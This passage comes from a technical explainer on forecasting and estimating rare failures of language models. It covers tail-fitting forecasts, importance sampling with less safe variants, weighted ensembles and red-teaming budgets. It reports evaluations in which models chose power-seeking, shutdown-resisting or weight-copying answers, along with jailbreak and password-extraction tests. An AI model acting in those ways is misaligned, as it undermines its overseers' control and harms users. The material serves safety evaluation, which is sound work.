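ψ increases with p and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The evaluator can therefore extend a line on this scale as far as needed without forecasting a probability above 1.

The survival probability S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. For the i-th highest of the m test scores, i/(m + 1) is a standard estimate of this share. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the ten highest scores therefore run from about the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to those ten points by least squares:

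log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among n prompts. Its survival probability is 1/n, so

−log n = a · Q(n) + b, which gives Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

The last step turns the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The formula in Jones and colleagues' paper has log n − b where this one has log n + b, but the minus sign doesn't follow from the line above it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) use the plus sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

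### A worked forecast

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has one of at least 0.01. Between these two thresholds, −log p halves from 9.21 to 4.61. If the straight-line trend continues, −log p halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Prompts | −log p | ψ | p of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
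| 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | −0.83 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 1.15 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

For this line, a is −3.32 and b is −11.98. With the minus sign, the formula would give a failure probability of 0.993 at 100 prompts, where the test measured 0.0001, and 0.998 at 10,000 prompts. The error is presumably only in the printed text, since forecasts made that way would have been useless.

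### Why the tail might be straight

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the highest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three types as the number of draws grows. The Fréchet type comes from heavy tails, where very large values remain fairly common, and the Weibull type from tails with a hard upper limit. The Gumbel type comes from tails in between, where each additional unit of score divides the share of remaining prompts by roughly the same factor. In the example, every 0.69 added to ψ leaves a tenth as many prompts. Dividing by a constant factor means subtracting a constant from the logarithm, so log S falls in a straight line.

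An evaluator can't tell from the theory which type applies. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They liken drawing more prompts and keeping the worst one to running more optimisation steps. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the line will fit.

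A tail of the Gumbel type can still be curved at the sample sizes an evaluator can test. Normally distributed scores have this type of tail, but their log survival probability curves downwards as the score rises, so a straight line fitted to the upper end of the distribution overestimates the highest scores in a larger sample.

### Three measures of deployment risk

From the fitted line, Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities.

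Worst-query risk is the highest per-prompt failure probability among the n deployment prompts. In the example, it is about 0.10 for 10,000 prompts. It matters when users can find the worst prompt and send it repeatedly, as they do with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training).

Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold τ. The evaluator finds the n at which the line reaches τ, and the frequency is 1/n. In the example, setting τ to 0.5 gives a frequency of about one in 540,000 prompts.

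To estimate aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure in n uses, the evaluator simulates deployments. The evaluator takes most failure probabilities from the test results and uses the line for those beyond the range of the test. In the example, with 10,000 prompts, the top 1% would produce 0.57 failures on average, so the aggregate risk would be about 43% even if the other 99% never failed. The worst prompt would typically have only a one-in-ten chance of failing. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to fail.

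### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a Claude model without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

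They compared the line, which extends the upper end of the data, with a log-normal baseline, which assumes that ψ follows a normal distribution and estimates its mean and spread from all the test scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
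| Harmful instructions: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful instructions: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For worst-query risk, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error of 1.7 seems high by comparison. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the baseline 72%. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3, but the baseline's by less than 0.1.

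The misaligned choices came from a separate experiment about power-seeking, resisting shutdown, and copying the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions under about 100,000 system prompts, which are the instructions a developer gives a model for a particular job, and p was the probability that it chose the misaligned answer. The average absolute error in the worst-query forecasts was 0.05 for the line and 0.12 for the baseline. But a developer mainly needs a forecast when no test prompt has made the misaligned answer the more likely one, and on those questions the error was 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues averaged or otherwise combined the answers to ten questions, neither method was clearly better.

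The forecasts can also help plan red teaming. With a fixed budget, a red-teamer could generate many prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku or 10 to 100 times fewer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 223 such settings, the forecasts identified the model that would find the more dangerous prompt 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' most dangerous prompts differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

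### The probability that goes into the forecast

Most of the results on harmful instructions give the probability of one exact sentence or of a keyword within it. A model that gave the same instructions in different words would score low, so the forecast would understate the harm, and the ten highest-scoring prompts may not be the ten most dangerous. Angell and colleagues say they used a fixed sentence because sampling takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using more accurate per-prompt estimates in the same forecast.

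Jones and colleagues ran a smaller check with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting an answer as useful if it contained the keyword anywhere. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 1,000 to 10,000 prompts. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would also be the highest in deployment. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the test but above it in deployment, they forecast the rise above 0.5 75% of the time.

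Sampling creates another problem, because some of the highest observed failure rates are partly due to chance. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true failure probability of 1%, and the evaluator samples 100 answers to each. There is a 97% chance that at least one prompt will fail five times or more. A line fitted to the ten highest observed rates would then predict even higher rates in a larger deployment, although all the prompts are equally likely to fail. The evaluator can reduce this error by sampling new answers to the highest-scoring prompts and fitting the line only to those results.

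### How much ten points can fix

Even when the tail is exactly straight and every p is exact, a line fitted to ten random points is uncertain. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated that, for a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, the root-mean-square error is about as large as the error from misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of 25. For the line in the worked example, an error of that size would give a forecast of 0.007 or 0.49 when the true value at 20,000 prompts is 0.15.

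The line also tends to be too high. Scores at the top of a sample are, on average, rarer than the formula i/(m + 1) implies, and least squares with log S on the vertical axis makes the score rise too fast with the number of prompts. When the deployment is 100 times larger than the test, Schwarzer and Niekum find that the average forecast matches the highest score expected from 4.6 times as many prompts as the deployment contains. This bias probably explains much of why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. An evaluator can remove it by choosing different positions for the ten points or reading the line at a slightly smaller n, but neither change removes the random error.

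*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* calls this overestimate the "safety-favorable direction". Schwarzer and Niekum warn against relying on it as a safety margin, because its size depends on the tail and on how far the line extends.

Ten points are also very weak evidence of whether the tail is straight. Statisticians describe the tail's shape with a number ξ, which is zero for a straight tail, positive for a heavy one and negative for one with an upper limit. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of an estimate of ξ as (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of points. For a straight tail and ten points that is about 0.32, although the formula is reliable only for much larger samples.

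Small samples can give misleading estimates of ξ. In Zhou's experiments, adding noise to a model's input appeared to raise ξ by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. A standard test of fit had accepted all the small-sample curves, so passing such a test is little evidence that the estimate is reliable. The experiments used toxicity ratings of single answers rather than per-prompt failure probabilities, so they bear only indirectly on the forecasts.

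The choice of scale also affects how heavy the tail looks. On the original scale from 0 to 1, Zhou's ratings appeared to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the estimates of ξ fell to between −0.18 and 0. That gives some support to using an unbounded score and a nearly straight line. But for two of the four models, the 95% interval for ξ lay entirely below zero, and a straight line would overestimate the risk for such a tail.

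### An unseen cluster of prompts

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even if they do, the test may contain none of the prompts that will matter most. Suppose that in the worked example, one prompt in 20,000 has an unusual format that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain five of these on average, but a test of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing none, in which case its scores would produce the same line as before.

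The forecast of worst-query risk would be 0.32, when the true value was at least 0.9. The forecast share of prompts that fail more than half the time would be one in 540,000, when the true share was about one in 19,000. Fitting the line more carefully wouldn't help, because the 1,000 scores contain no information about the unusual format.

Schwarzer and Niekum built a test of this kind, in which users tried to extract a secret password from a model. Most prompts used ordinary tricks, but 0.32% ended in text that an algorithm had optimised against the model. The small test sets usually contained none of these optimised prompts, while the deployment sets usually contained at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum designed the experiment to make the forecast too low, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

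Their results on real prompts are stronger evidence. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, the public collection of conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and in one of the worse examples it was off by a factor of about 60.

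These results differ from Jones and colleagues', whose forecasts were usually too high. A likely reason is that a single set of instructions produced all of their prompts about a given substance, while thousands of people wrote the WildChat prompts for their own purposes. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the straight line may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than it reflects the model. If so, a straight line on one set of prompts is weak evidence that the same model will produce one on another set.

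Forecasts become less accurate when the deployment prompts come from a different distribution than the test prompts. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of password trick and the deployment prompts from the other kinds, the average squared error rose 4.5-fold. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the first, and adjust the model to reduce the line's error on the second. In the password game, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On WildChat, a version that changed the model very little reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

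A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In an early run without safeguards, the forecast error fell sharply, but the highest chance of leaking a new password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk score. To use the method, the developer needs training examples of the rare kinds of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on kinds of task that had appeared in training.

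### Checking a forecast

An evaluator can test the method on data they already have. From 1,000 scored prompts, the evaluator picks 100 at random, fits the line to their ten highest scores, forecasts the highest score among the other 900, and compares the forecast with the actual score. Repeating this with many random splits gives a typical error for a ninefold extrapolation. The error for a hundredfold extrapolation will usually be larger. The splits also share the same prompts, so they aren't independent tests.

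The evaluator can also leave out the ten highest scores and fit the line to the next 90. If the ten lie well above that line, the tail may be heavier than the method assumes, or the test may have just reached a more dangerous kind of prompt. In either case, a forecast from the original line is unreliable. The evaluator can similarly compare forecasts from lines fitted to the top 5, 20 and 50 scores. If the forecast worst-query risk varies from 0.1 to 0.6, the evaluator should report that range instead of a single figure.

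Reading the ten highest-scoring prompts takes little time and is often more informative than another statistical test. If nine of them rely on the same trick, the line is mainly a forecast for that trick. The evaluator can fit a separate line to several hundred examples of any other kind of prompt that seems dangerous.

None of these checks can detect a kind of prompt that is missing from all the data. To find one, the evaluator needs a larger or more varied sample. In the example with the unusual format, the evaluator would need about 60,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one with that format. Most of the prompts would need only a few sampled answers each, because the line depends only on the highest scores and the evaluator can stop sampling a prompt once its score is clearly not among them.

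## Estimating a rare failure by making it more common

A forecast of the worst prompts needs a failure probability for each test prompt. Naive sampling estimates this by running the model many times and counting failures, but small probabilities require a very large number of runs. An estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If the office assistant deletes files in one out of a million answers to some prompt, observing 100 failures takes about 100 million answers to that prompt alone. Several methods need far fewer answers because they make the failure more common in the sample and then correct for the change.

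### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a second model, the proposal model, which fails more often than the original. For a fixed prompt, let P(o) be the probability that the original gives the answer o, and Q(o) the probability that the proposal gives it. As before, the judge's verdict B(o) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The per-prompt failure probability p is the total probability of the failing answers, and multiplying and dividing by Q(o) doesn't change it:

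p = Σ P(o) · B(o) = Σ Q(o) · [P(o) / Q(o)] · B(o).

The second sum is an average over answers from the proposal. The evaluator can therefore draw k answers from the proposal and calculate

p̂ = (1/k) Σ w(oᵢ) · B(oᵢ), where w(o) = P(o) / Q(o).

The ratio w(o) is the answer's weight. Suppose there is only one failing answer, which the original gives once in 10,000 tries and the proposal gives half the time. Its weight is 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 answers from the proposal will be failures, so the estimate will be about 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000, which is the correct probability. The typical error is about 3% of that value. Naive sampling would need ten million answers for the same precision, and 1,000 answers from the original would contain no failure 90% of the time.

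The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is p, because each draw has an expected value of p by the equation above. The only condition is that the proposal has some chance of giving every failing answer that the original can give.

How far a single estimate is likely to be from p depends on the variance:

Var(p̂) = (1/k) · [Σ P(o)² · B(o) / Q(o) − p²].

A term in this sum is large when the proposal gives a failing answer much less often than the original does. The variance would be zero if the proposal gave only failing answers, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal p, so one answer would be enough to estimate it. Building that proposal would require already knowing the original's failures, but a good proposal comes close to it.

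This is difficult for long answers because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that even modest differences at each token can accumulate into highly variable weights. Suppose the two models' token probabilities typically differ by a factor of about 1.2, up or down at random. If answers are 20 tokens long, an average over 10,000 weighted answers is about as precise as one over 4,500 equally weighted answers. If they are 200 tokens long, it is about as precise as an average over three.

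### A less safe variant as the proposal

Angell and colleagues use a less safe variant of the tested model as the proposal. They create it by shifting the model's activations while it writes. A stronger shift produces harmful answers more often, but it also makes the answers less like the original model's, so the importance weights vary more.

They reduce this variation by blending the variant with the original. At each token, the software mixes the two models' probabilities:

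Q = (1 − α) · variant + α · original.

If α is 0.1, no single token can have a weight above 10. This rules out infinite weights, but over 100 tokens the limit is 10¹⁰⁰, so very large ones are still possible. The software can also use the variant to generate only the first few tokens and the original to generate the rest. The weight then depends only on those first tokens, because the original generates the later ones in either case. This should work best when the first words largely determine whether an answer turns harmful.

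The evaluator has to choose the strength of the shift, the value of α and the point at which the original takes over. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method. They first collect answers from variants with randomly chosen settings. For each candidate setting they then calculate

L = −(1/k) Σ w(oᵢ) · B(oᵢ) · log Q(oᵢ),

where Q is the candidate and w compares the original with the mixture of random settings that produced the answers. The setting with the lowest L gives the highest probability to the failures in the collection, with each failure counted in proportion to how readily the original would produce it. Calculating L needs no new answers, only one pass of the stored ones through the network. But if none of the random variants produced a certain kind of failure, that kind is missing from the sum and can't influence the choice.

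To check the method, Angell and colleagues compared it with their repeated-sampling experiment, which used 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. There, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when judged on few answers per request, but less safe after 1,000. For most requests, importance sampling with 1,000 answers gave probabilities similar to those from all 10,000. The researchers estimate that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and report that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

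This check left out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. The reference figures are also rough near that limit. If one of the 10,000 answers was harmful, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

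### Rewording and unseen prompts

Estimates that need less compute make it practical to compare many versions of the same request. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated probability was about one in eight million, but it was 28% for the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer.

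Ordinary sampling can easily confirm the 28%, but not the one in eight million. If the proposal missed some of Llama's ways of answering, the true figure would be higher and the change from rewording smaller. Rewording still clearly has a large effect. In a check with 100 ordinarily sampled answers per prompt, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11 of 100 requests in their original wording and to 61 in their worst rewording.

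The estimates can also forecast the risk from unseen prompts. Let G(τ) be the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is then

1 − G(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of test prompts exceed τ, for example, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 63%. Angell and colleagues used this formula to make forecasts from 30% of their 7,725 reworded prompts, and the forecasts matched the other 70% well. Unlike the straight-line forecasts from extreme value theory, the formula can't predict a probability higher than any in the test. They split the prompts at random, which put different wordings of the same request in both groups, so the experiment tested forecasts for new wordings more than for new requests.

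### Splitting and weighted ensembles

Splitting needs no proposal model, because it calculates a small probability as a product of larger ones. If a failure requires six stages, and a run has a 10% chance of reaching each stage from the one before, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The evaluator runs the model until some runs reach the first stage, restarts many copies from those points, and repeats this for each later stage. With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate would have a typical error of about 23% if the restarted runs were independent. Naive sampling would need more than 18 million runs for the same precision.

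Restarted copies share their beginnings, so the real error is larger. The evaluator must also be able to observe the stages that lead to the failure. If the failure is the office assistant deleting the wrong files, the earlier stages might be opening the wrong folder and listing its contents. Splitting doesn't work if one unlikely token causes the failure without any warning, because there is no earlier stage from which to restart copies.

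*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that scientists developed to simulate how proteins bind to each other.

1. Start N answers to the prompt, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend every answer by a fixed number of tokens.
3. Sort the partial answers into groups according to how likely they seem to end in failure, and add up the weights in each group to get its total, W.
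4. Give each group n places, for example an equal share of N. Fill them by drawing answers from the group at random, in proportion to their weights and with repeats allowed. Give each drawn answer a weight of W/n.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at each checkpoint. Then finish the answers and add up the weights of those that fail.

Suppose that at the first checkpoint, 98 of 100 partial answers look like refusals and two look like the start of a harmful answer. If each group gets 50 places, each apparent refusal has a weight of 0.0196 and each potentially harmful answer has a weight of 0.0004. If five of the 50 potentially harmful answers end in failure and none of the apparent refusals do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Naive sampling would have finished only two potentially harmful answers and probably found no failure.

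The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups. Let v be the chance that a partial answer ends in failure if the original model finishes it, and let S be the sum of weight times v over all the answers. At the start, S equals p. Extending an answer may raise or lower its v, but the average change is zero. In step 4, each of the n drawn answers has an expected v equal to the group's weighted average, and their weights still add up to W, so the expected value of S stays the same. At the end, v is 1 for failures and 0 for the rest, so S is the estimate.

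The groups do affect the variance. Each group adds W²/n times the variance of v within it, so a good grouping puts together answers with similar chances of failing. Liu and colleagues grouped early partial answers by the similarity of the model's activations, because a judge's score means little after only a few words. They grouped later partial answers by the judge's score.

The test used a small model trained on children's stories, which gave a toxic answer to one prompt about once in 80,000 tries. Each estimate used 14,336 answers, and the estimate was repeated with 40 random seeds.

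| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Efficiency relative to naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |

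The last column shows the variance of naive sampling divided by the variance of the method. Liu and colleagues report this ratio only for weighted ensembles, but it can be calculated for Angell and colleagues' method from its standard deviation. The best grouping only halved the number of answers needed, and a poor one was worse than naive sampling. Another grouping based on activations did not reduce the number. An evaluator has to choose the grouping before seeing which works best.

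Liu and colleagues also compare the average estimates with a reference of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ and judge their own method more accurate. But the reference is too imprecise to rank the averages in the table. It comes from about a million ordinary answers, only 13 of them toxic, so its typical error is 28%.

On each of three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble's estimate was closer to the reference than the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method. For two of the requests, failure was common, with probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, and naive sampling with the same 1,024 answers would have varied about as much as the weighted ensemble or slightly less. For the third, failure had a probability of 0.25%, and the weighted ensemble varied less than half as much as naive sampling would have. Each comparison used only five seeds.

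### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Pernice and Aranguri's Logit Path Extrapolation also uses a less safe variant, but it needs no weights. It mixes the two models' logits:

mixed = α · original + (1 − α) · variant.

This is the variant at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. The evaluator measures the failure rate at several values of α where failures are common. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises. They fit a line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extend it to α = 1.

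For example, suppose the mixed model fails in 48 of 100 runs at α = 0.5, in 12 at 0.6 and in 3 at 0.7. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by four. Extending this trend to α = 1 gives a rate of about one in 2,100. The forecast is sensitive to chance, however. With five failures at 0.7 instead of three, the fitted line would give one in 650.

Pernice and Aranguri save runs by starting near the original and lowering α in steps of 0.05, with only ten runs at each step, until at least half the runs fail. They then work back towards the original with up to 100 runs per step, and stop at the first step without a failure. This stopping rule can make the forecast too high. If the true rate is 0.5%, there is a 39% chance that 100 runs will include a failure, and the observed rate will then be at least 1%, or at least twice the true rate.

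They report that the method needs up to 30 times fewer runs than naive sampling to rank prompts, but this figure doesn't apply to estimating each prompt's probability of failure. They took harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, had refused 100 times in a row, and divided them by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 tries. They then used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked the requests the model had complied with above the rest. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same score.

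Logit Path Extrapolation also did better than importance sampling in this comparison. But the importance sampling drew its answers directly from the less safe variant, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better when each is at its best.

### Making difficult inputs more common

The methods so far change which answers appear for a fixed prompt. When failures depend on the input, an evaluator can draw difficult inputs more often and reweight them, as Wu and Hilton do for single-token outputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, apply this to school mathematics problems, using nine templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template can produce about 100,000 different problems. A model fails a problem if its most common answer, usually from 4 to 24 tries,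 is wrong.

The failures were concentrated in particular inputs. On a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems that contained the fraction 2/7. On a template about sweet coffee, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors came from problems where the recipe called for one cup of water. The model often converted between cups and teaspoons unnecessarily.

Kim and colleagues find such patterns with the cross-entropy method. They first fill each blank with every option equally often. After each round, they shift each blank's probabilities towards the options that appeared in the problems the model failed, weighting each failure to correct for the earlier shifts. After ten rounds, they mix the resulting distribution with the original one. If the original makes up 10% of the mixture, no problem can have a weight above 10, because they mix the distributions over whole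 problems rather than token by token. The method needs only the model's outputs.

At best, the method reduced the number of runs needed for a confidence interval of a given width by a factor of 156. This was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template about the area of fruit, with a vote among 16 answers. With a vote among four, the reduction on the same template almost disappeared. For many other combinations of model and template, the factor was between one and five. Voting removes random errors and leaves those that a particular input causes every time, which are the errors this method can target.

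Kim and colleagues checked their 99% intervals by repeating each estimate 100 times, and reported only settings whose intervals contained the reference value about 99% of the time. The failure rates they worked with were mostly well above one in 100,000, the rate that corresponds to "five nines" reliability. Models that all looked nearly perfect still had different failure rates. On one template, Qwen's was 0.061%, about 2.4 times that of gpt-oss.

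An evaluator of the office assistant could write templates with blanks for the task, the type of folder and the date. The estimate would apply to the distribution of filled-in templates. To estimate the failure rate in real use, the evaluator would have to replace the equal probabilities used in the weights with how often those tasks and folders occur among users.

### Following a score

Dorman and colleagues borrow methods from statistical physics for behaviours that have a score φ(o) instead of a simple pass or fail. They define a series of biased distributions in which high scores are more common:

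Q_b(o) = P(o) · e^(b·φ(o)) / Z(b),

where b sets the strength of the bias and Z(b) makes the probabilities add up to one.

These distributions can't be sampled directly, so the method uses transition path sampling. The software takes an answer, cuts it at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. If the new version scores at least as high as the old one, the software keeps it. If the score is lower by d, it keeps the new version with probability e^(−b·d) and otherwise keeps the old one. After enough steps, the answers follow the biased distribution.

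The evaluator combines answers from several values of b and solves a set of equations for the unknown Z(b). P(o) cancels from the numerator and denominator of each weight, so the weight depends only on the score. This avoids the long products of token ratios that make ordinary importance sampling unstable. The basic method doesn't need access to the model's parameters or activations, as long as the evaluator can have the model continue a partial answer.

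Dorman and colleagues asked how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. For one prompt, they compared their method with ordinary sampling of 4.2 million answers, with both methods generating about the same number of tokens. Their method estimated the probabilities of events several orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling could detect. Some of the rarest estimates changed by nearly 100% when they doubled the number of steps, so Dorman and colleagues trust only the order of magnitude of these estimates.

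Many of the hardest texts were nonsense, such as a name that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the formula counted as one very long word. The method also depends on a score that changes gradually. Whether the assistant deleted a file is a yes-or-no outcome, so the evaluator would need a substitute, such as a judge's rating of how close the assistant came to deleting something.

### A way of failing that the proposal misses

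The most serious problem with importance sampling occurs when the original and the proposal fail in different ways. Suppose the office assistant issues a delete command once in 1,000,000 uses and overwrites files with blank text once in 100,000, so its true failure rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The proposal issues delete commands half the time but overwrites files only once in a billion uses.

An evaluator who draws 10,000 answers from the proposal will find about 5,000 delete commands, each with a weight of 0.000002. The estimated rate is therefore 10⁻⁶, with a 95% interval of about 2% on either side. The true rate is 11 times higher, but nothing in the sample shows that the estimate is too low.

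The estimator is still unbiased. An overwritten file would have a weight of 10,000, but a sample of this size has only a one in 100,000 chance of containing one. If it did, the estimated failure rate would jump to about 1. Averaged over all possible samples, these rare estimates that are far too high balance the many that are too low. If the proposal could never overwrite a file, the estimator would be biased.

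Liu and colleagues measured a version of this error. They set up several methods to find stories above a high toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The true probability rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, but Angell and colleagues' method gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ because its proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Weighted ensembles grouped by activations came within about 2% of the reference value. They are less prone to this error because the original model writes every answer, though a failure that looks harmless at first still gets fewer runs than it would under naive sampling.

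Logit Path Extrapolation has the same weakness as importance sampling. As the mixture moves towards the less safe variant, delete commands become more common but overwritten files don't, so the extrapolated line estimates only the rate of way A.

### Checking an estimate

The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size of the failures, the number of equally weighted failures that would give the same precision:

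(Σ w)² / Σ w².

If one of 1,000 failures has 500 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size is about nine, and that one failure accounts for a third of the estimate. A low effective sample size is a reason to distrust the estimate, but a high one is only weak reassurance. In the example with the two ways of failing, all 5,000 weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 5,000, the maximum. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the highest effective sample size, 4,085, came from the random grouping, which found no failures in 91% of its runs.

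The evaluator can also average the weights of all the proposal's answers, including the harmless ones. This average should be close to 1. If it is 0.6, the sample probably lacks answers that make up much of the original's output. The check can't detect that a failure as rare as way B is missing, because its absence would change the average by only 0.00001.

Using several proposals is more likely to reveal a way of failing that one proposal misses. Angell and colleagues mention variants made through prompts or further training as alternatives to their own. If one proposal gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶ and another gives 10⁻⁵, and neither estimate depends on a few large weights, the higher one is probably closer to the truth, because missing a way of failing lowers the estimate. The evaluator can also draw answers from a mixture of the proposals and weight each answer by P(o) divided by its probability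 under the mixture. A failure then has a small weight if it is common under at least one proposal.

If an earlier search has found an example of way B, the evaluator can calculate that example's probability under both models without drawing new answers. A weight of 10,000, when the other failures have weights around 0.000002, would show that the proposal undersamples this kind of failure.

The most direct test is to compare the estimate with one from naive sampling, but this is practical only where failures are fairly common. The evaluator can run both methods on prompts with failure rates above one in 1,000, or on an earlier, less safe version of the model. If the two estimates agree, the calculation is right and the proposal covers the common ways of failing, but rarer failures may still be of a different kind. In the example, about 300,000 ordinary runs would have a 95% chance of including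 at least one in which the model overwrites a file, and the evaluator could read that run to see what the proposal had missed.

### Choosing a method

Naive sampling is the best choice whenever the evaluator can draw enough samples, because it doesn't rely on a proposal distribution, which can miss some ways of failing if chosen poorly. The other methods are useful for rarer failures, and the right one depends on the kind of failure and what the evaluator can access.

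| Situation | Method | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are common or runs are cheap | Naive sampling | Outputs | Cost rises in proportion to rarity |
| A less safe variant fails in the same ways as the original | Importance sampling | Token probabilities of both models | Misses failures that the variant doesn't produce |
| Partial answers show signs of a coming failure | Splitting or weighted ensemble | Ability to continue partial answers; activations help | Little or no saving if the signs are poor |
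| Many prompts need ranking by risk | Logit Path Extrapolation | Logits of both models | The trend may not stay straight |
| Failures depend on a few features of the input | Cross-entropy method over templates | Outputs | Little saving if failures are spread evenly |
| The behaviour has a gradual score | Transition path sampling | Ability to continue partial answers | Slow to settle; high scores may be nonsense |

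## Estimating or bounding a failure without finding an example

Red teaming, naive sampling and importance sampling can estimate a failure rate above zero only if they find at least one failure. If a model fails only on inputs that nobody can construct, all three give an estimate of zero, however much computing power the evaluator has. To get a higher estimate, the evaluator has to use the structure of the network.

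### Why a deceptive model might still be detectable

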